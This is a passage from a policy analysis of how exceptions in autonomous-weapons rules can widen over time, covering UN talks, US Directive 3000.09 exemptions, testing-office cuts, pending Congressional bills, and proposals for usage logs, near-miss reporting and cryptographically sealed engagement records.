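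Support for binding rules had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and midway through the conference the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked it.

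Russia's delegate had said in September that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey also opposed a binding instrument. China and Britain welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, but neither called for a treaty in its September statement. Austria warned that another round of discussion wouldn't settle anything.

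Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The director of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay puts civilians at risk, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Both the praise and the criticism are reasonable, since the experts now have a mandate to write an instrument but any state can still block it from becoming law. Governments will mostly write their own exceptions until at least 2028.

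### A rule without exceptions

Some decisions may not need an exception. One use of AI that Schiff would prohibit is removing a human from the chain of decisions critical to a president's orders, including orders to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This ban would turn a commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review into law.

The argument for automatic missile defence largely fails for nuclear launches. A ship's crew may die if its gun can't fire immediately, but a president who waits can usually still retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive a first strike. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and start a war, which is far worse than an interceptor destroying an aircraft by mistake. It's also hard to think of a first exception that would sound reasonable and could later be widened. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was vulnerable because an exception for incoming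 missiles was easy to imagine and hard to refuse.

The line is harder to draw when AI helps inform the president. Software that filters radar data could influence a launch decision even though a person gives the order. Schiff's wording covers actions critical to "informing" the president, but leaves unclear when a filter has replaced a human.

Schiff's nuclear rule also has exceptions, because his bill exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that only identify targets from all of its bans on uses of AI. An early-warning satellite is arguably an unarmed platform, and the software behind it may only identify missiles. Schiff probably didn't intend to exempt them from the nuclear rule, and one sentence could stop the exceptions from applying to it. But a drafter who wants an absolute rule has to check it against every general exception elsewhere in the text.

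### When firm limits cost lives

The strongest argument against firm limits is that people will die while a crew obeys them. A close-in gun that can hit a missile only in the last 2 km of its flight has less than seven seconds to shoot, even if the missile is fairly slow. A five-second wait would leave under two seconds, and a faster missile would arrive before the gun could fire. In John Hawley's view, the Army's rule after the 2003 accidents that Patriot crews must get permission for each engagement had a similar effect.

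Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on where the weapon is. Suppose a delay lets one extra missile through in every 100 engagements, and each such missile kills 20 sailors. That is an average of 0.2 deaths per engagement. Suppose the delay also prevents one mistaken shot at an airliner with 150 people aboard in every 1,000 engagements, which saves an average of 0.15 lives per engagement. Requiring the delay would then lose more lives than it saves. In a busy strait, where such mistakes might be twice as common, the delay would save 0.3 lives per engagement, more than the 0.2 lost. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a navy should set stricter limits where civilian traffic is heavy instead of one limit for all seas.

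Crews may also ignore a limit they think will get them killed. They can switch to automatic mode early to avoid a delay, or press "approve" without looking. If commanders tolerate this, crews learn that written limits don't matter, including the ones that protect airliners. A looser limit may therefore be safer than a strict one if crews would follow the looser limit but evade the strict one.

Supporters of firm limits can accept much of this, because a firm limit need not be tight. A navy could allow automatic fire out to 30 km and still require a decision before anyone extends it to 33 km. It could test the limits with crews in exercises before adopting them, and provide a short waiver for unforeseen emergencies. A clear limit also makes disobedience easier to detect. An investigator can establish that a ship fired at 45 km, but may never settle whether that was "local" defence. If crews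 keep breaking a limit, the navy should find out whether the limit is wrong before punishing them, and change it openly if it is.

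## Reviewing weapons before use and after each change

A firm limit on an exception is of little use unless somebody checks that the weapon stays within it. Directive 3000.09 gives American officials several chances to notice an exception widening. They decide whether a weapon is exempt, lawyers review it, testers try it out, and senior officials approve it before troops receive it. Exempt weapons skip only the senior officials' approval. The armed services then watch for changes that require repeating some of these checks. These provisions come from the 2023 text, which the department may since have replaced.

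### Who decides that a weapon is exempt

Deciding whether a weapon is exempt matters most, because a weapon that officials wrongly treat as exempt never reaches the senior reviewers who might catch the mistake. The Department of Defense wants officials to document each exemption, whichever purchasing route the weapon takes, but the directive doesn't specify who decides or what the record must contain. A programme office could probably comply with one line citing the exemption. A reviewer would learn much more from a record of the attack the weapon is meant to stop, how long a crew would have to respond, and how far away the weapon may fire.

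A working group of officials from the policy, purchasing, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants the weapon is therefore probably the first to judge whether it needs that review. It knows the weapon best, but has a reason to avoid a review that might delay fielding.

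The exemptions also depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, not on everything the weapon can do. A launcher that could hit a truck is exempt if officials intend it only for urgent defence against missiles, so its later use matters as much as the original decision. Combatant commanders need specific approval from the senior reviewers to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption or to modify it for such use. But this rule relies on commanders to recognise the exemption's limits, and one who reads "local defense" broadly won't think approval is necessary.

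### One weapon, three changes

Suppose the Army develops a launcher to protect a desert base from cruise missiles. It can fire automatically while watched by a soldier who can stop it. The programme office records that the launcher is exempt from senior review because it defends a staffed base against attacks that require a quick response. Lawyers review it, testers fire it at practice targets, and the Army fields it.

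Two years later, attack drones start arriving in groups of twenty, and the Army updates the software to let the launcher shoot at them. Drones are equipment, and twenty at once is a saturation attack, so the launcher is still within its exemption and no senior official has to approve the change. Army lawyers must review the modification, and the Army must test it. The Pentagon's operational test office can direct extra tests of the new mode. It is less clear whether anyone has to write a new record of the exemption, because the directive calls for one before development and before fielding, and an update to a launcher already in service may count as neither. If crews begin to use the automatic mode against single, slow drones, the attack is no longer urgent and the commander needs approval.

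The Army then moves the launcher, with its software unchanged, to a base beside a European city with a busy airport. The exemption still applies because it has no geographical limit, although a mistaken shot is now much more likely to hit an airliner or drop wreckage on a street. The directive requires legal review when a service buys or modifies a weapon, so the move does not trigger one. But the Army, together with the under secretary for research and the test office, must monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. The commander in Europe must also use the launcher in a way that is consistent with its testing. A careful commander would ask whether anyone had tested it near airliners and keep it out of automatic mode until someone had.

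Finally, the commander asks for the launcher to fire automatically at launch sites 60 km away, to stop the attacks at their source. The exemption covers weapons that "intercept" attacks, and destroying a launch site doesn't intercept anything. The change therefore needs senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it before formal development. They must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The commander may not use the launcher this way without both approvals or a waiver from the Deputy Secretary.

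The launcher would apparently need senior review even if a soldier chose each launch site, because its autonomous mode disqualifies it from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

| Change | Main provisions | Who decides | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fielding | Written record of the exemption, legal review, testing | Probably the Army | No |
| Drone swarms added as targets | Legal review and testing of the modification | The Army, with the test office | No |
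| Move to a European city | Monitoring for changes that need new tests | The Army, with the research under secretary and the test office | No |
| Automatic fire at launch sites | Review of uses outside the exemption, ban on unapproved use | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | Yes |

The directive is strictest about the attack on launch sites, which is also the change people are most likely to notice. It is weakest on the move to the city, where the danger grows although the weapon stays the same. If the launcher had gone through senior review at the start, the move might have led to another review, because a substantially different environment is a ground for repeating it. No equivalent rule applies to exempt weapons. The department could fix this by requiring officials to reconsider an exemption whenever a weapon moves to a very different place.

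### What counts as a substantial change

Once senior officials have approved the launcher for use against launch sites, a new version needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that the approval no longer covers it.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects that the department doesn't define a "substantial" update or say how often officials should re-evaluate a model that is retrained or keeps learning. The paper, by a group at Harvard and the US Army War College, also reports warnings from critics, some of them in the defence industry, that AI weapons may enter service without rigorous review.

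The directive sets no threshold for which changes require a new review, but it refers to the scope of the approval, so officials can set a threshold by defining that scope. If they approve the launcher only against rocket launchers within 60 km of one base, adding supply trucks as targets clearly requires a new review. If they approve it against "ground targets", hardly any change to its targets will require one.

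The directive also sensibly compares a new version with the one that officials approved, not with last month's software. Suppose each monthly update changes how the launcher classifies 2% of the objects in a fixed set of tests. After ten months, the software could differ from the approved version on as many as 20% of the objects. But the directive doesn't say when the comparison must be made, and that omission may be a bigger problem than the missing definition.

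The gap is wider for exempt weapons than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest, because the rule on substantial change doesn't apply to these weapons. The Army could replace all of the launcher's target-recognition software without senior review, as long as the launcher kept doing the same exempt job. The Army would still have to test the new software.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a different test for which systems need extra oversight. A system would qualify if it can't work without machine learning and the machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person approves them. An old launcher with fixed rules for recognising missiles would not qualify, but it would once engineers gave it a neural network to recognise drones, if its shots could kill people.

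Their main technical reason is that AI can be "brittle", meaning that it performs much worse in conditions unlike those in its training data, sometimes because of differences a person would think irrelevant. Testing in one place can add to the problem, because engineers tend to tune a system to the place where they test it. A weapon tested only in temperate parts of Europe might do badly in the tropics, even if its training included them. This is a good reason to treat the launcher's move as a change, though nobody altered the software.

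They propose benchmarks for each task, tests under deliberately altered conditions, audits of failures, and monitoring after deployment. Governments would agree on the standards in a voluntary international consortium and revise them as the technology changed. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to reveal secrets. The consortium would be easier to set up than a treaty but also easier to ignore, since a government could join and keep a bad result to itself.

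Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave the thresholds and intervals to this process. A workable rule might require a new review when the error rate on a fixed set of tests is at least one percentage point higher than the approved version's, and in any case after a year. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, but a programme office could not argue about whether it had reached them.

### Legal review and Article 36

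A treaty requires many countries to review whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. Some lawyers argue that every state has a similar duty, because it can't obey the laws of war with weapons it hasn't checked, but others disagree.

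The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's rule for legal review is stricter in one respect than its rule for senior review, because a modification can require legal review even if it isn't substantial.

Legal review is a limited safeguard against creep because lawyers ask whether troops could use a weapon lawfully, not whether its use still fits the reason for the exception. A ship's gun that fires automatically at single, slow boats might pass a legal review and still be a clear case of creep. Article 36 also leaves each state to review its own weapons and doesn't require it to publish the results.

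Software makes reviews harder because, unlike a bullet's design, it can change after the review. An update can alter how reliably an automatic weapon tells a fighter jet from an airliner, and the lawyers' conclusion may depend on that. Article 36 doesn't define when a changed weapon becomes a new one. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after approval. That is a sensible reading, but it would create a lot of work for lawyers if engineers updated the software every month. The word "method" in Article 36 may also help, since it suggests that a state should review a new way of using an old weapon, such as firing a defensive launcher at distant launch sites.

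A weapon that keeps learning in service is the hardest case, because it may have changed since lawyers approved it. Lawyers could approve limits on those changes instead of a particular version. For example, they might approve in advance any update that keeps mistakes about civilian aircraft below a set rate in testing, and review the weapon again if an update fails that test or adds a new kind of target. This kind of approval would be reliable only if the testing were good.

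### How much testing an update needs

Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that the launcher mistakes an airliner for a threat in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, because a launcher with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999 to the power of 3,000). If the software changed every month and each version needed its own tests, the Army would need about 36,000 tests a year.

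Nobody will fly that many aircraft past a launcher, so most of the tests would have to be simulations, which the directive calls for whenever feasible. A simulation is easy to repeat, but it includes only the problems that engineers thought of. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had faulty identification equipment, and a simulation in which this equipment worked on every friendly aircraft would not have revealed the danger.

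The Department of Defense also requires testers to look for new "operating states", such as standby or ready to fire. A change in how a weapon moves between states may require testers to retest the whole weapon. The loss of an American F-18 in 2003, after a Patriot crew readied launchers in automatic mode, shows why testing these changes matters.

### The Pentagon's test office

The directive gives much of the responsibility for testing changes to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director sets standards for testing changes and for collecting data after a weapon is fielded, and can order more tests when it gains a new operating state. For an exempt weapon, which no senior official has reviewed, this office may be the main check from outside the service that owns it.

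Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of testing scandals. In a letter criticising recent cuts, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross write that one of these scandals involved the Sergeant York, an air defence gun (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

Hegseth ordered those cuts in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that he wanted to reduce the staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Authorised civilian posts, some of which were presumably vacant, fell by 76%, from 126 to 30. They had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress.

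Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The argument has some merit, because the armed services have their own test teams and the directive requires them to test autonomous weapons even without the central office's oversight. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but also that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

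The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, since Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office's limited oversight of fast-track programmes is more worrying for autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon wants to buy quickly. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, and its staff warned that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. GAO's auditors identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but found no confirmed case of this.

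The office may shrink further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. It is unclear how much of this cut was already part of Hegseth's 2025 order. Congress had tried to prevent such a shortage. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties.

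Congress had not yet decided whether to accept the cut, according to the latest public documents. In June a draft bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed about $127 million for the office in fiscal 2027. The bill doesn't give the Pentagon's request or the previous year's budget, so it doesn't show whether the committee softened the cut. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in early September that Congress had not yet passed the defence authorisation act for 2027.

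Outsiders can also see less of the office's work than before. By the end of July it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a reasonable worry about detailed test results, but a weaker reason to withhold whole reports that had been public for years, since adversaries could already have copied them.

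### How many weapons have passed senior review

The clearest public figure is still the zero that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly gave in 2019. It covers only the policy's first seven years, before the revised directive and the recent push for autonomy, so it is a poor guide to what has happened since.

To judge how well the review works, people would need to know how many weapons were exempted as well as how many were approved. If officials had approved three weapons and exempted two, most autonomous weapons would be getting a senior review, but if they had approved three and exempted sixty, very few would be. That might still be acceptable if all sixty were ships' guns. The department could publish both totals without naming any weapon.

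### Putting the review into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review process from department policy into law and set criteria for testing. Much of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association. The version on Coons's website (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) would also require the department to sort autonomous weapons by the level of human judgment they need.

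Supporters want a law partly because President Trump has ordered a new directive. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes a warning from Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego has also raised the concern that a rapid revision might shorten testing.

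A law would make the review harder to remove, but it could also make gaps in the review harder to close. If Congress copied the 2023 rules without amendment, an exempt launcher could still move from a desert to a city without senior review. If the law also set the list of exemptions, the department could no longer close that gap by itself. The committee would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. This is a large task, and the office may lose two-thirds of its budget.

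## Records, incident reports and outside monitoring

Officials can review a change only if they know about it. They see software updates and requests for wider permission, but a crew can leave its gun in automatic mode a little longer each month without needing either. To notice that kind of widening, someone has to record how crews use the weapon and compare the record with the conditions officials first approved.

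### What a log would have to show

Suppose an army approves an air defence battery for a desert base. During raids, crews may use automatic mode against missiles and groups of drones within 10 km. At all other times, an operator must approve each shot. The table uses invented numbers to compare the battery's first year with its fourth.

| Entry in the log | What officials approved | First year | Fourth year |
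|---|---|---|---|
| Raids on the base | Not applicable | 36 | 240 |
| Hours in automatic mode | During raids only | 72 | 3,720 |
| Automatic shots at single, slow drones | None | 0 | 270 |
| Farthest automatic shot | 10 km | 8 km | 14 km |
| Location | Desert | Desert | Beside a town |
| Waivers in force | None | None | One, for 14 months |
| Typical time an operator took to approve a shot | No figure | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |
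| Recommendations that operators rejected | No figure | 10 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Near misses that crews reported | Crews must report all | 4 | 0 |

Two of these entries need little interpretation, because the original approval doesn't cover a shot at 14 km or at a lone drone. The waiver might cover both, so the log also has to include what each waiver permits, who signed it and when it ends.

The hours in automatic mode are harder to judge, because the base was raided far more often in the fourth year. In the first year, crews used the mode for two hours per raid. At that rate, 240 raids would account for 480 hours, which leaves 3,240 unexplained. The raids may have become longer, or crews may have stopped switching the mode off. An investigator could tell which if the log recorded when each attack began and ended.

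As with any series of small steps, the comparison has to go back to the first approval and not just to the third year.

The log should also record measurements rather than labels. Senator Tim Kaine has described a proposal to end funding for offensive operations against Iran, with an exception for self-defence. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) notes that the administration already characterises most of its operations there as defensive. A battery commander could similarly describe every target as an urgent threat. That description would be much harder to defend if the log showed a single drone 14 km away, flying at 60 km/h.

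### When operators stop saying no

In the first year, operators rejected 10 of the battery's 200 recommendations, or 5%. If each recommendation still had a 5% chance of rejection, the chance of no rejections in another 200 would be 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 0.00004. If an army ran the same check on 500 such batteries, the chance that even one would have no rejections by luck would be less than 2%.

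So something has probably changed, though the calculation assumes that the recommendations are independent and about as difficult as before. If most of the fourth year's recommendations came from a few large missile raids, few of them may have warranted rejection.

The figure also can't show whether the change is good or bad. Suppose engineers improved the software so that only 0.5% of its recommendations are wrong, and operators still catch every mistake. The probability of 200 recommendations in a row without a rejection would then be about 37%. But operators who had stopped checking would produce the same log. Shorter approval times wouldn't prove that they had stopped, because operators also get faster with experience.

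The army could test whether crews still check recommendations by planting false targets. It might replay an airliner's radar track, have the system label it a missile and recommend firing, and lock the launcher so that nothing fires if the operator approves. Suppose an attentive crew rejects 90% of these recommendations and a crew that has stopped checking rejects 20%. If the army planted ten false targets and treated five or fewer rejections as a failure, it would misjudge either kind of crew less than 1% of the time.

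Airport security already works this way. Software adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Testing an air defence crew with false targets is more dangerous. The crew could miss a real missile while studying a fake track, and a software fault could lock the launcher at the wrong moment. The army would probably confine the tests to exercises and quiet periods, but crews might learn when to expect them. A crew that checks carefully during a quiet period also may not do so during a raid.

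The test is still useful because the two explanations call for opposite responses. Better software might justify openly deciding to give the operator less to do. A crew that has stopped checking needs better training or a different display, and officials shouldn't cite its record as proof that the machine rarely needs correcting.

In automatic mode, the nearest equivalent is the number of shots that operators stop. A low number is even more ambiguous, because an operator may have seen the mistake but had no time to stop the shot.

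### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a battery locking on to a friendly aircraft before the operator cancels the shot. Recording near misses matters because wrong shots are too rare to reveal a trend. The records would also show how often operators prevent accidents, a figure missing from Bode and Watts's study of air defence accidents.

Reported near misses at the invented battery fell from four to none. Safety might have improved, or crews might have stopped reporting, especially if the officer who receives the reports also writes the crews' evaluations. American civil aviation encourages reporting by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator and giving them some protection from penalties when they do. A military version could send reports to a safety office outside the crew's chain of command. The battery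 could also record some near misses automatically, such as any launch order that an operator cancels.

But near misses show only part of the problem. If a ship's gun automatically fires at and hits a slow boat that turns out to be hostile, nothing has failed, even though the exception may have widened. A military that records only incidents will miss successful uses like this, which are the most likely to become normal.

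### The Coons-Reed bill

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would write weapons review and some monitoring into law. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons and have a way to switch off any that behaved in an unintended or illegal way.

Before the military fielded a weapon, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify that a regime was in place to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it act in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 already requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for new tests. Monitoring use as well is an improvement, because crews can widen an exception without changing the weapon's design or environment.

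Each verification would last three years. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. The variant has to resemble a weapon that went through the review itself, not just another variant, which seems to limit how far a weapon could change through a series of small approvals. But Coons and Reed don't define "substantially similar" or make clear when a variant's three years begin.

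They would also require a review of any weapon that officials had exempted under the directive, as if the military had never deployed it. This would be a strong remedy for exemptions that nobody has looked at in years, but the bill's own exceptions remove much of its effect. The bill exempts supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that intercept urgent attacks from both the review and the monitoring duties, even though this is the exception that people fear will widen.

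Coons and Reed also made that exception broader than the one in the 2023 directive, in two ways:

- The bill keeps the urgent attack and the materiel target, but drops the word "local" and the list of things the weapon may defend. A launcher far from any base could qualify if it intercepted an urgent attack.
- An exempt weapon would escape the general duties on human judgment, monitoring and testing as well as senior review.

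The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply, as would the directive's duties while they remained in force. The senators may have just wanted a shorter clause. But a bill meant to strengthen oversight would put a wider exception into law, and most legislators who voted for it would probably not notice.

Another exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to review such a weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives, then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. If no committee objected, the regime's rules would no longer apply to the weapon, apparently including the three-year limit on verifications.

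The comparison with supervised weapons is a sensible test, but the procedure treats a committee's silence as permission. Even an objection might not stop the secretary. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress veto an executive decision without passing a new law, and a veto by a single committee has the same legal flaw.

The secretary would have to report to Congress every January until 2037 on "the administration of this section". Coons and Reed don't list what the report must contain, so a secretary could comply without giving any figures like those in the table above. Another clause lets the under secretary waive an updated legal review "temporarily" and "for longer than one year". This looks like a drafting slip, and the senators presumably meant no longer than one year.

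### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require some of the record-keeping that the Coons-Reed text lacks. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that restores manual control. The weapons would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

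Such records can settle disputes that witnesses can't. For example, Aegis's record of Iran Air Flight 655's altitude exposed the ship's crew's mistake. Recording a weapon's "logic" is easy when it follows fixed rules about speed and direction. A neural network has no such rules to record, so the useful record would be the sensor data, the label the software chose, its confidence score and the software version.

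The committee would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like the requirement for target-selection records, its value for missile defence depends on whether it covers exempt weapons. If the final text combined these duties with the Coons-Reed exceptions, new weapons would have better records than old defensive ones.

The House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would establish a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. This would cover more of a system's life than a repository of accidents would, but because the programme is about AI, it may leave out older automatic guns. The House also wants updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons,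 according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

None of these provisions had become law by early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said leaders might release the text of a combined package that weekend. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the defence bill might be paired with a measure to fund the government beyond 11 December.

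The main public dispute was about money for the war with Iran, not autonomous weapons. That could help the monitoring provisions survive, because nobody was campaigning prominently against them, or it could make them easy to trade away. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of surviving, since each chamber proposed a form of it.

### What Congress already learns

Congress has required some reporting in earlier defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 gives the secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of a change to Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to notify the committees of waivers.

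The first duty is useful now that President Trump has ordered a new directive. If the Pentagon finishes the directive without publishing it, the committees should still hear about it within a month. The notice of waivers lets Congress see whether urgent exceptions are becoming routine, provided officials also report when each waiver ends.

However, most of these duties are tied to the senior review. When officials decide that a ship's gun is exempt from that review, they neither approve the gun under it nor waive it, so Congress may not be told. Congress may also not be told when a crew starts using the gun in a new way. The department already has to document its exemption decisions, so Congress could ask for an annual count of them and for any changes in how each weapon has been used since.

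Members of Congress can't inspect thousands of logs, so they rely on auditors who can see secret material. GAO has already helped by documenting the strain on the Pentagon's test office. But the Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would repeal the requirement for GAO to review missile defence acquisition programmes. This might do little harm to the monitoring of automatic modes, because the reviews concentrate on cost, schedules and testing, and a committee could still request an audit of those modes, though it would have to remember to do so.

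The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department, has access to classified records, and can examine operations as well as purchases. But a president can remove an inspector general, and President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

Parliaments elsewhere often know less. British legislators can publicly question a minister about autonomy, but the Ministry of Defence doesn't normally publish its rules of engagement. A committee could therefore know that a ship has an automatic mode without knowing when its crew may use it.

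### How much has to stay secret

Armed forces have good reasons to protect the raw logs. An enemy who knew how quickly a battery responds, or which objects its software confuses, could design a raid to defeat it. Even the rejection rate might help an enemy trying to get an armed drone past a cautious crew.

Most of the indicators can still be useful when published in less detail. An army could report, for example, that it exempted six weapons last year, renewed two waivers and extended automatic fire to one new kind of target, without naming the weapons or giving their ranges. Auditors with security clearance could check the totals against the logs, and the army could delay publication until an operation was over.

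Secrecy is a weaker objection to collecting the data. A battery's computer already calculates each target's speed, distance and direction, so saving those figures adds little danger if the army protects them as well as it protects the software.

Self-reporting is a harder problem because the unit that has widened an exception usually keeps the record, and its commander has little reason to draw attention to the change. Automatic logging would record the gun's 3,720 hours in automatic mode without anyone having to report them, but it doesn't help if an officer can delete the file. The unit should therefore send its log to an office outside its chain of command, or at least seal the log so that any later change would be obvious.

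### Sealed records between states

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes a method for sealing such records under a treaty, so that states could prove, without handing over military secrets, that a human had controlled an attack.

Under the proposal, a state would keep a detailed record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and did. It would run the record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string. The state would give the string to an international body and keep the file.

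If another state later claimed that a machine had chosen the target, inspectors could ask to see the record of that engagement, while all the other records stayed secret. They would run it through the same function and compare the result with the string they already held. If the two matched, nobody had altered the record since the accused state deposited the string.

If a missile defence system is permitted to fire automatically, the record could show who switched on the automatic mode, when, and what the radar was tracking. There would be no human approval of the shot to record, but these details would be enough to check whether the use was within the exception.

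A matching string doesn't prove that the record was genuine when it was deposited. A state could stage a video of an operator pressing a button, or deposit nothing for an illegal attack. Prompt deposits would leave less time for staging, and inspectors could compare the records with wreckage, radar data from other countries or footage from witnesses. A missing record for a known attack would be suspicious. Attacks at sea with no witnesses would be much harder to check.

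The deposits could also reveal how often a navy fires. The navy could reduce that risk by sealing each day's records under a single string, even on days when it doesn't fire.

Ordinary inspection is less promising. Inspectors can count missile launchers or check whether a missile is longer than a treaty allows, but a ship's gun looks the same whether or not it needs an operator's approval. Its software would be among some of a navy's most closely guarded secrets. Even if inspectors were allowed to examine it, they couldn't be sure the crew would use the same version in a war, because the navy could install another after they left, perhaps in minutes.

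Exceptions make violations even harder to prove. If a treaty banned all automatic modes, finding one would prove a violation. But if it allowed them for missile defence, inspectors would also find them on lawful ships, and could identify a violation only from records of when crews used them and against what.

States are unlikely to adopt such a system soon, since the CCW's experts wouldn't keep even a reference to traceability. But an army can seal its own logs without a treaty. A battery could deposit a string with the inspector general every day, which would protect the log against the battery's own commander.

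### Records that nobody acts on

The US Army knew about Patriot's faults before the 2003 accidents, so more data would not have saved the three airmen unless someone had been required to act on it.

Reports can even make a widened exception harder to reverse. Suppose the invented army tells its legislature each year that crews are spending more time in automatic mode, and the busy legislators say nothing. When a critic objects in the fifth year, a general replies that the army has reported the practice openly and nobody has complained. The general is right about the reports, but no official ever decided that crews could use the mode outside raids.

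A rule could state that receiving a report doesn't count as approving anything in it. Each report would list the uses outside the original conditions, and a named official would have to either stop each one or sign a decision allowing it, with reasons. If the official did neither within, say, 60 days, permission for that use would lapse.

Exceptions should lapse by default rather than continue, so that delay stops the widening instead of entrenching it. A waiver should likewise end on its expiry date unless someone more senior than the person who first granted it agrees to extend it. The three-year limit in the Coons-Reed bill follows this principle, although it wouldn't apply to the exempt missile defences.

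If a battery fails to send its log, returning it to the conditions that officials first approved would usually be a safer penalty than suspending the whole weapon. A raid might have destroyed the battery's communications, and switching off automatic mode could then kill the people at the base. Under the original conditions, crews could still fire automatically at missiles within 10 km during a raid, but they would lose the extra 4 km and the shots at lone drones until the log arrived. A commander might also need an emergency override lasting a few days, which the system would record.

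A near miss should not trigger a penalty by itself, because a crew that loses its automatic mode whenever it reports a mistake will soon stop reporting mistakes. It makes more sense to penalise crews for failing to report.

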